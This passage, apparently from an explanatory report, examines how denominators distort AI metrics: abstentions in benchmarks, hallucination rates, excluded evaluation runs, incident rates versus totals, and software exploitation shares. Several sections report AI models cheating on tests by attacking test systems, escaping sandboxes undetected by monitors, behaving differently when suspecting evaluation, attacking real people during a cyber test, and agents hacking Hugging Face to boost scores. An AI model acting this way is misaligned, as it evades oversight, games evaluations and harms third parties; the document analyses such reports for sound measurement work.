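| Model A | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 600/1,000 = 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 400 of 500 | 10 of 50 | 410/550 = 75% | 41% |

Comparing the models at equal coverage is fairer than scoring them on the 550 questions that both attempted, because each model then chooses from the full test and skips the same number of questions. On the 550 shared questions, A would get 465 right, or 85%, and move ahead of B if it does as well on the 50 hard ones as on the other hard questions. But B chose those 550, and a model that ranks questions well will choose the ones that suit it. The shared set also leaves out nine-tenths of the hard questions, so it can't show how either model does on them.

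SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. This selection probably put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, as with jailbreak sets built from older models' failures.

### Scoring every question or bounding the score

The simplest remedy is to keep every eligible question in the denominator. If the evaluator wants to know what the model could have scored with no missing cases, the results can still give a range. With c successes and m missing cases out of D eligible questions, the score would be at least c/D, if every missing case were a failure, and at most (c + m)/D, if every one were a success. The width of this range is m/D, or 100% minus the coverage. The arithmetic is the same for a harm rate, but the upper bound is the worst case.

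GPT-4o's bounds on SimpleQA are 38.2% and 39.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's are 28.9% and 63.9%, so the results do not establish which model knew more of the answers. The 63.9% figure is implausible, since models tend to skip questions they would get wrong. If we assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done no better on skipped questions than on attempted ones, its upper bound falls to 44.5%, which is its accuracy on attempted questions. The two models' ranges still overlap, and the 44.5% is better read as an optimistic ceiling than as an estimate.

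A serious drawback of counting abstentions as failures is that it rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model can gain by guessing but never lose. They imagine a Model A that never states a falsehood and says when it is unsure, and a Model B that is similar but always guesses. Suppose both know 600 of 1,000 answers and B guesses the other 400, getting 40 right. B scores 64% to A's 60%, but gives users 360 false answers. On attempted questions, A scores 100% and B 64%, so in this case the score with the shrinking denominator is the better guide to which model to trust.

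Wei and colleagues tried to balance the two by taking the harmonic mean of overall correct and correct given attempted, which they call the F-score. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and A is the coverage, the mean simplifies to

F = 2c/(1 + A)

If a model answers a further small share ε of the questions, with probability q of being right, its F-score becomes 2(c + qε)/(1 + A + ε). The score rises when q is greater than c/(1 + A), which is half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can favour guessing and credit Kalai with pointing it out.

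Their alternative is to subtract a penalty k for each wrong answer and divide by the total number of questions. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right, q, exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The choice of k can decide the ranking. GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no penalty, but at a penalty of 1 GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2. The order switches at a penalty of about 0.38, so anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

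### Hallucination rates

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models. The report's summary puts this range next to results from a separate test of knowledge and belief, and a reader could easily take the 94% figure to mean that one model got 94% of its answers wrong.

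The figures come from a test of 6,000 questions by the company Artificial Analysis, and the denominator is unusual. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained, and define

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + abstained)

The rate excludes correct answers. It is the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions, so it measures how often a model answers anyway when it does not know. The AI Index does not print the formula, but its figure of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku matches the paper's.

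When a model's error rate is its wrong answers divided by its wrong answers plus abstentions, a better model can have a worse rate. Suppose an old model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 300. Its successor gets 800 right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 80. The successor makes fewer errors, but the rate rises from 40% (200 of 500) to 60% (120 of 200).

| | Old model | New model |
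|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 800 |
| Wrong | 200 | 120 |
| Abstained | 300 | 80 |
| Hallucination rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Wrong among attempted | 200/700 = 29% | 120/920 = 13% |
| Wrong among all questions | 20% | 12% |

The hallucination rate rises by half even though the number of wrong answers users receive falls from 200 to 120. If the new model still correctly answers the 500 questions that the old model got right, its 120 wrong answers all fall among the 500 that the old model did not. The fixed-set test corrects the misleading rise by comparing both models on this second group, where the share of wrong answers drops from 40% to 24%.

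The same arithmetic can produce a false improvement. If a later version of the new model became so cautious that it abstained on 300 questions it used to answer correctly, it would have 500 correct answers, 120 wrong ones and 380 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would fall from 60% to 24% with the same number of wrong answers. The AI Index interprets a lower rate as a sign that a model knows more or is better at recognising when it is unsure, but this version would have improved in neither way.

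Readers can check real models using the published results. Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered incorrectly. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the paper's other figures give the same quantities.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong among correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
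| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, and it gives the fewest wrong answers. But when it does answer, it is wrong more often than any other model in the table. Jackson and colleagues recommend models like it for systems that can look things up, where a response of "I don't know" can trigger a search. The last column is more relevant for someone reading its answers without a search tool.

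Jackson and colleagues use a different figure, the Omniscience Index, as their main score. It subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and divides by all the questions, so abstaining cannot shrink the denominator. This is the penalised score with a penalty of 1. One weakness, which they point out, is that a model that never answered would score 0 and come fourth out of 36. In practice, the lowest attempt rate among those models was 42%.

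The AI Index also gives hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% from another leaderboard, which measures how often models add false information when summarising documents. Although both measures are called hallucination rates, the Index warns that their scales are not directly comparable.

### Broken benchmark tasks

Evaluators, like models, leave out tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in a real software project, and the evaluator runs tests on the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the research group's own runs of the benchmark, confirms that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, leaving out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access.

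For example, a model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%. On all 500 tasks, it would score between 71.6%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.2%, if it solved them all. Another model that scores 74% on all 500 could rank above or below it.

The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard would be 59.8% without the 16 tasks Epoch AI excluded, compared with 59.9% on the full set. Leaving out 16 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 points, but models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in earlier runs, so these tasks do not seem exceptionally hard. This check covers only Epoch AI's 16 tasks, not OpenAI's 23.

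Repairing a task is better than dropping it, and Anthropic did this for later models, which it scored on all 500. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks are themselves faulty, which would be 25 to 50 tasks, more than either developer left out. Removing a task that no correct program could pass makes the score more accurate if the evaluator removes it for every model.

### Failed runs and retries

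An evaluator can justify excluding a case if the reason has nothing to do with how the model performed. A power cut in the evaluator's data centre qualifies, but a run that reaches its time limit usually does not, because weaker models tend to run out of time more often. It also helps to fix the exclusion rule before seeing the results, apply it to every model and publish the number of exclusions with the reason for each. Readers can then work out the lowest and highest scores the model could have received if the excluded cases had counted.

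*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research, keeps runs in the score even if they were incomplete or reached the time limit. Seven models each attempted 50 cases three times, and the analysis covers all 1,050 attempts. Only runs that failed because of the test's infrastructure, and earlier tries that a retry replaced, do not count.

Evaluators need a strict rule for when to rerun a task, because checking failed runs for technical faults more closely than successful ones will raise the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of runs. If the evaluator reruns every failure once and keeps the second result, the expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%. Even if the evaluator wrongly attributes only one failure in ten to the infrastructure and reruns it, the expected score rises to 62.4%.

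*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, deals with lost runs differently. Each model attempted each item three times, except where an error by the company hosting the model left fewer usable attempts. The score averages the attempts on each item first and then across items, so losing one attempt on an item makes the result noisier but doesn't change the item's weight. The score would still be biased if hosting errors were more common on attempts that were going badly, such as very long ones.

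A run that has to be excluded from one measure may still belong in another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The run doesn't belong in a measure of hacking skill, because success was impossible, but leaving it out of a count of cheating attempts would hide one of the most serious cases.

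### Refused runs in a sandbox test

In December 2026 the institute published results on whether monitoring programs can still catch misbehaving agents. One experiment asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

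If the refusal share was the same in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in 45% of 36%, or about 16%, of all runs. The earlier models' share of all runs cannot exceed their share of attempts, so it was also below 15%. Mythos 5.2 therefore still does worse when all runs are counted, but the gap could be anywhere from one or two percentage points to 16.

The 45% is evidence about ability, which matters most if someone finds a way around the refusals. The 16% is how often this version did what the experimenters asked with its outside safeguards turned off. If a later version refused everything except the escapes it was best at, the 45% would rise and the 16% would fall.

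### Runs in which the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) introduced the results that Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set out in full in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so evaluators may be tempted to discard those runs and score only the rest.

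If the test had 1,000 runs, discarding 96% of them would leave 40. If the model misbehaved in none of the 1,000, we could be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions was below about 0.3%, but with only 40 runs that limit rises to about 7%. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would show no misbehaviour in 40 runs about 30% of the time. Collecting 1,000 runs without suspicion would take 25,000 runs in total.

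Discarding runs can also bias the rate, which is a bigger problem than sampling noise. If the model misbehaved in 30 of the 1,000 runs, and all 30 were among the 960 with suspicion, discarding those 960 would lower the rate from 3% to 0%. Calculating bounds does not help much, because with 960 runs missing, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0% to 96%. The 40 remaining runs are also unlikely to be typical. The scenario may have been unusually realistic in those runs, or the model may simply have written little about its reasoning.

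How many runs a filter removes depends on what counts as suspicion of being tested. The 96% includes every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if it then rejected the idea. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, LessWrong) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic uses in its own audits. A judge looks for evidence in the model's internal activity that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The judge found such evidence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Discarding that 43% would leave 57% of the transcripts, though the 96% and 43% figures come from different tests.

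In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. A rule that dropped every run in which the model reasoned that its targets were simulated could have excluded the original incident.

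Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion may have caused it. An evaluator can keep every run in the denominator and report the rate of misbehaviour separately for runs with and without suspicion. cheema wants Anthropic to go further and estimate how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and in which direction. Comparing the two groups of runs would not be enough, since the scenarios that make a model suspicious may also be those that tempt it most. A better experiment would use the same scenarios and vary only how strongly the model suspects a test.

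## Incidents per deployment: falling rates and rising totals

An evaluator can usually keep a set of test questions fixed. A product in use has no fixed set, because the number of conversations, trips or medical decisions grows with the number of users. Harm can then grow even as each use becomes safer, since

total harm = harm rate × exposure

Total harm rises whenever exposure grows by a larger factor than the rate falls. If a developer halves the harm rate while use triples, total harm rises by 50%.

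A tiny rate can also stand for a great many people. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, quote this figure and put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. If the share had not changed by then, it would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. (The 0.15% measures how many users show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT made things worse.)

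Public databases of AI incidents give neither the rate nor the total. They draw mostly on news reports, so

recorded incidents = share of harms reported × harm rate × exposure

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 2% of harms are included in an incident database. There are then 1,000 harms and 20 recorded incidents. The next year, use doubles and the harm rate halves, so there are again 1,000 harms, but journalists have become interested and the database now includes 5% of them. Recorded incidents rise by 150%, to 50, although total harm was unchanged and each use was half as likely to cause harm.

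Mengesha and colleagues found a more extreme case when they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described patterns across many users, one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A second database, run by the OECD, had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

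### Choosing a denominator

Santoro argues that self-driving cars are the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist, because regulators can obtain data on both crashes and miles driven. For deepfakes, nobody has settled whether to count the files people generate, the people who see them or the situations in which one could do damage. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but Santoro wants the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, which nobody collects. The number of companies would make a poor denominator because it can hardly grow further. If each company screened twice as many applicants by machine, harms per company could double with no change in the software.

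Healthcare has better records than most fields, and Santoro describes three possible denominators for its incident rates. The table applies them to an invented hospital that links 30 adverse events to AI in one year.

| Denominator | What it counts | Invented total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference | Every output of an AI system, whether or not a clinician sees it | 3,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
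| AI-assisted decision | Every documented recommendation to which a clinician responds | 60,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Patient encounter involving AI | Every encounter in which an AI system is active in any way | 15,000 | 1 in 500 |

Each denominator can produce a different kind of false improvement. If the supplier sets its software to recalculate every patient's risk score twice as often, the rate per inference halves even though nothing changes for patients. If the hospital adds an AI tool that schedules appointments, many more encounters involve AI, which dilutes the rate per encounter. The rate per decision is harder to dilute in these ways, but it may leave out alerts that clinicians ignore, and those could include some of the most serious failures.

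Santoro thinks AI-assisted decisions could in principle be counted if health records flagged them, but most do not yet do so. Even a well-measured rate would have to be compared with unassisted care to show that AI had caused the adverse events, since some patients would have fared badly anyway. He also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. Otherwise, a hospital could lower its overall rate by extending a tool to more patients for whom it works well, without improving outcomes for patients for whom it works poorly.

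### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for cases where the data are poor. An analyst starts with a monitoring question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted and the timeframe: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" Mengesha and colleagues' agreement with Santoro is not independent support, because he advises a project run by some of the same institutions.

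The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods. The best evidence is direct measurement by an authoritative source, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst uses the two trends to place the question in one of four categories.

| Trajectory | Harm per exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
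|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep monitoring in case controls fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue the current approach |

The categories do not show whether total harm is growing, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a "mitigating" trend can coexist with large and increasing harm. A "concentrating" trend can also coexist with falling harm when exposure shrinks. Suppose an app loses 600,000 of its million users, mostly casual ones, and harms fall from 100 to 80. The rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users, so the trajectory is "concentrating".

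Mengesha and colleagues interpret a "mitigating" result as a sign that existing safeguards are working. A growing share of harmless uses would produce the same result, unless the monitoring question defines exposure as risky uses only, as their question about self-harm does.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The question is how many conversations each year are harmful, meaning that a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them. A conversation can count as harmful even if it led to no injury.

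No source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who are in the United States and divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. This gave about 34 million US chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. To get the exposure, they assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week.

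To estimate harm, the researchers needed the share of replies that were undesirable. OpenAI had published results for successive models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, partly as charts and relative changes. The researchers estimated from these results that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these shares to every chatbot.

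| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | ×0.56 |
| Other relevant conversations | 1.6 million | 8 million | ×5 |

Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations grew by about two-thirds. (The paper gives the change in the rate as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the fraction is upside down.)

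Given the assumptions, the fall in the rate passes the fixed-set test. If chatbots had answered 2024's 4 million conversations with the 8% failure share of late 2025, about 320,000 would have been harmful instead of 2.4 million. Most of the fall comes from better replies, and a small part comes from use being heaviest late in 2025, when replies were best. If use had been level all year, the harmful share would have been about 40% instead of 33%.

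But the improved replies are an input to the calculation. Harm in each month is exposure multiplied by the assumed share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure returns that share. The 2024 rate of 0.60 is the 60% that the researchers assumed. The division also mostly cancels errors in the user estimates. If the true share of users with relevant conversations were 0.3%, harm and exposure would both double, and the rate would still be 0.60 in 2024 and 0.33 in 2025. The rate therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results, while the totals also depend on the estimated number of users.

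Those results may not apply to typical conversations. OpenAI chose difficult ones, so the 60% figure probably overstates how often its older model failed in ordinary use. The results also cover only OpenAI's models, whose share of chatbot traffic had dropped to about 60% by the end of 2025.

### What the annual totals hide

The estimates behind the yearly figures imply that weekly harm rose and then fell to slightly below its starting level, although the yearly figures themselves suggest steady growth. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users had a relevant conversation each week and 60% of these went badly, which makes about 31,000 harmful conversations. The weekly total rose with use to around 145,000 in July 2025, before OpenAI's newer model arrived. In December 2025, 0.15% of 243 million users and a failure share of 8% give about 29,000. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their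 method records a spike and reversal within a period as a change in one direction.

The reversal depends on assuming that every company's chatbot improved as much as OpenAI's. If the other 40% of the market had stayed at a 60% failure share, the overall share in December 2025 would have been about 29%, with around 105,000 harmful conversations a week. The rate would still have halved since January 2024, but the weekly total would have more than tripled. Data on how other companies' chatbots respond is therefore the most useful missing evidence, ahead of a better count of users.

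Mengesha and colleagues expressed their uncertainty as weights on the possible classifications: 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. They assumed that the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two either way and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values for all four quantities many times and classified each draw.

The 31.6% weight on "unclassifiable" includes an adjustment for doubt about the trend's direction, so it is not the chance that there was no trend. With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and is nearly flat in only about 4%. The method subtracts the rising share from the falling share, divides the difference among the four trajectories, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". Total harm increases in about 85% of the same draws, but none of the weights reflects this.

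The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated both from the same user numbers. An error in those numbers would raise or lower both together and leave the rate unchanged, so independent draws overstate how much uncertainty about users adds to uncertainty about the rate. The right amount of uncertainty for the reply shares is a matter of judgement, and the weights are best read as a rough summary of the researchers' confidence.

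The method does not produce an answer to every question. Mengesha and colleagues found that breaches made up 87% of recorded security incidents at large financial companies in one year and 96% in the next. These figures probably overstate how often attacks succeed, because companies deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators, who supply the data, mainly after a breach. The unsuccessful attempts that should make up most of the denominator are missing, so the researchers gave no answer.

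### Crashes per million miles

Better data are available for cars. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that autonomous vehicles drove 57 million and 187 million miles in those years. Incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, while the number of incidents nearly doubled. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

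The crash counts are official, but the mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation. The researchers took the distance that Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven by December 2025 and divided it by Waymo's share of the industry. They had two figures for that share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports, and used the average. With 49%, the industry drove about 234 million miles in 2025 and the rate is 4.4 crashes per million miles. With 68%, it drove about 137 million miles and the rate is 7.5. The rate falls either way, but by anywhere from a fifth to a half. The 49% seems the better guide because it is a share of miles.

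The same two figures are evidence that crash reports per mile differ between companies. If Waymo drives 49% of the miles and files 68% of the crash reports, it files about 2.2 times as many reports per mile as the other companies combined. Waymo's cars may drive on busier streets, the company may report crashes more fully, or the two shares may cover different periods, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that its cars are more dangerous. At these rates, the industry's average would fall if the other companies grew faster than Waymo, even if no car became safer.

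Road type could have a similar effect. If a fleet has 90 incidents in 10 million miles on city streets, then adds 10 million motorway miles with 10 incidents, its rate drops from 9 to 5 per million miles, although the city streets are as dangerous as before. Weather, time of day and the presence of a safety driver or remote helper also matter. A fair comparison between years would match miles on these features, or at least report city and motorway driving separately.

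Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used data on autonomous vehicles to check how well news reports track real events. They compared 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, with records from California, where companies that test these vehicles must report collisions within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had zero to four incidents a month, while California's records had up to 22 collisions a month.

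The two series were nearly unrelated. Their correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.199. The researchers also used each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. (The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its dates span 74.)

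Abraham and colleagues also calculated incidents per million miles for December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data. The number of incidents was roughly flat and the rate drifted down, which they take as a sign that more driving, not greater danger, explains the incidents people hear about. The evidence for this is weak. The downward trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it could easily be chance. The numerator also appears to be the news-based count, which the same paper shows to be a poor guide to collisions. Even with accurate mileage, a fall in news stories per mile could just mean that editors had tired of minor crashes.

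For deepfakes, the researchers had no equivalent of mileage, so they used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star software they like. The denominator was the number of stars for eight deepfake tools, with older stars counting for less. The risk signal adjusted for this proxy jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. The jump persisted when the researchers varied how quickly old stars lost value. But these checks do not show that stars measure exposure, because someone can star a tool without using it or make many deepfakes without starring any tool.

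### A 1.5% rate and tens of thousands of incidents

Incidents during AI development have even less of a common denominator. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September 2026 Axios article, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. It also reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. The two figures come from different pools, so the number of incidents is not 1.5% of some total number of runs.

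| | 1.5% | Tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 5.5 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and possibly others |
| Behaviour | Attempts to escape a sandbox | Sandbox escapes, website hijacking, attempts to bypass monitors and more |
| Setting | Adversarial tests that the model could not solve without escaping | Internal testing and real use |
| Denominator | Test runs | None given |
| Source | Anthropic's system card | Unnamed people |

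According to Mills's sources, companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage can amount to tens of thousands of incidents. But at 1.5%, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 incidents. Reaching 20,000 would take about 1.3 million runs, all as tempting as Anthropic's adversarial tests. Most runs are presumably more ordinary, with fewer escape attempts per run, but the tens of thousands of incidents also include many other kinds of behaviour. Nobody can calculate an overall rate from what the companies have published.

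Either the incident rate or the total could change without any change in the models. A company that ran more routine tests would lower its incidents per run, and one that looked harder for misbehaviour would increase its total. Judging a company by the total alone would give it a reason to stop looking. A useful report would give the number of runs and incidents for each type of test and, separately, for real use.

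Both figures also leave out severity. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies, and some were failed attempts. But in one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to improve their results on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. A plain count might include it as one incident or as several hundred, depending on whether events or agents are counted.

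### Software flaws that attackers exploit

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that researchers find, and security companies often respond to concerns about this by citing the share that attackers exploit. The German news article *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November and described the exploited share as stable at about 1.4%. CVE.ICU, which also tracks recorded flaws, had counted 97,664 for the year so far, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

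If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. At a share of 1.4%, CVE.ICU's counts would include about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and about 1,370 for 2026.

Over a longer period, the share has varied widely. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) puts VulnCheck's figure at a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 and at 1.4% for January to June 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the share fell by about a quarter even though the number of flaws newly found to be exploited grew by 10%, because the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%.

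Other counts show the same pattern. According to Cisco's research unit, Talos, recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's narrower count reached 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

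Part of the fall in VulnCheck's share may be due to timing. The company divides the number of flaws first found to be exploited in a period by the number published in that period, and these are often different flaws. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, always half a year after publication. With 20,000 flaws published every half-year, the share is 400 in 20,000, or 2%. If publications then jump by 45% to 29,000, the next share is 400 in 29,000, or 1.4%, even though new flaws are just as likely to be exploited eventually. Garrity cautions that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up. He also counts the flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, which avoids much of this problem. That count was about 200 for flaws published in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), despite the surge in discoveries.

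Recorded flaws are also a doubtful measure of exposure. When AI finds a flaw that has been in code for ten years, the discovery enlarges the denominator without giving attackers a new weakness, though it may draw their attention to an old one. Epoch AI (2026) suggests that the spike in recorded flaws may partly reflect greater interest in looking for them. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, shows recorded and exploited flaws as "Two counts, never one ratio" because more organisations can now file records.

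That rule seems too strict. The share helps a security team decide what to fix first, because it shows that attackers have exploited only about one recorded flaw in 70. Ratios are also useful for comparing groups of flaws. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall figure, so there is no sign so far that AI finds unusually dangerous flaws. But the share cannot show whether attacks are becoming less common. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of that.

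### The dispute between rates and totals

The argument for publishing totals can be set out in four steps.

1. A harm is no less serious because many harmless uses took place around it.
2. Total harm is the harm rate multiplied by exposure.
3. Exposure to AI can grow faster than harm rates fall.
4. A falling harm rate therefore does not show that AI is doing less harm, and anyone who claims that it is needs to give the total.

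Few people would dispute the opening premise, since someone who receives a dangerous reply in a crisis gains nothing from the good replies that other people received. Total harm is the rate multiplied by exposure, and the estimates for self-harm conversations and car crashes are examples of exposure growing faster than the rate fell. The conclusion follows, but it is modest. The disagreement is over the further step of judging developers, or AI in general, by total harm.

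One objection is that totals penalise scale. Suppose company A has 100 million users and causes one harm per million users, or 100 in all, while company B has a million users and causes 20. A's total is five times as high, although its product is 20 times safer. If all of B's users switched to A, total harm across the two companies would fall from 120 to 101, but A's total would rise. A regulator who ranked companies by their totals would discourage the safer one from growing.

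This is a good reason not to compare companies by their totals, but not a reason to avoid adding up harm across a whole market. The market total in the example falls when users switch, as it should. Companies also influence their own exposure. A developer's decision to make a chatbot available to 100 million more people has predictable consequences, and the harm rate alone does not measure their size.

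Another objection is that totals omit the harm that AI prevents. Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis must subtract the harm avoided when AI displaces something worse. They estimate that autonomous vehicles had 1,021 incidents over 187 million miles. If human drivers would have had more than about 5.5 similar incidents per million miles on the same trips, the vehicles prevented harm overall, even though their own incident total nearly doubled. Trips that nobody would otherwise have made need separate treatment, because they add incidents without preventing any.

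The comparison is much harder for the self-harm conversations. In 2025, 8 million of them contained no harmful reply, five times as many as in 2024, and a chatbot may have helped someone in many of these. How much good they did depends on whether the users would otherwise have called a helpline, spoken to a friend or told nobody. A helpful conversation may also prevent more or less suffering than a harmful one causes. Nobody has measured either quantity, so neither developers nor critics can assume they know whether the benefits outweigh the harm from the 4 million harmful conversations.

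Harm avoided is therefore worth estimating too, and the estimate requires the total. It would not settle whether the deployment is fair, because the people who benefit may not be the people who are hurt, as when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian who has never ridden in one.

Totals matter most for harms where a single occurrence would be a disaster. If each run of an AI system independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in 100,000 runs is about 10%. Suppose developers then cut the risk per run by 90%, while the number of runs grows a hundredfold to 10 million. The chance of at least one disaster rises to about 63%.

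## Cost per token and the measured price of safeguards

A falling price can mislead in the same way as a falling harm rate, because use may grow faster than the price drops. AI companies charge by the token, and

cost of a task = cost per token × tokens used

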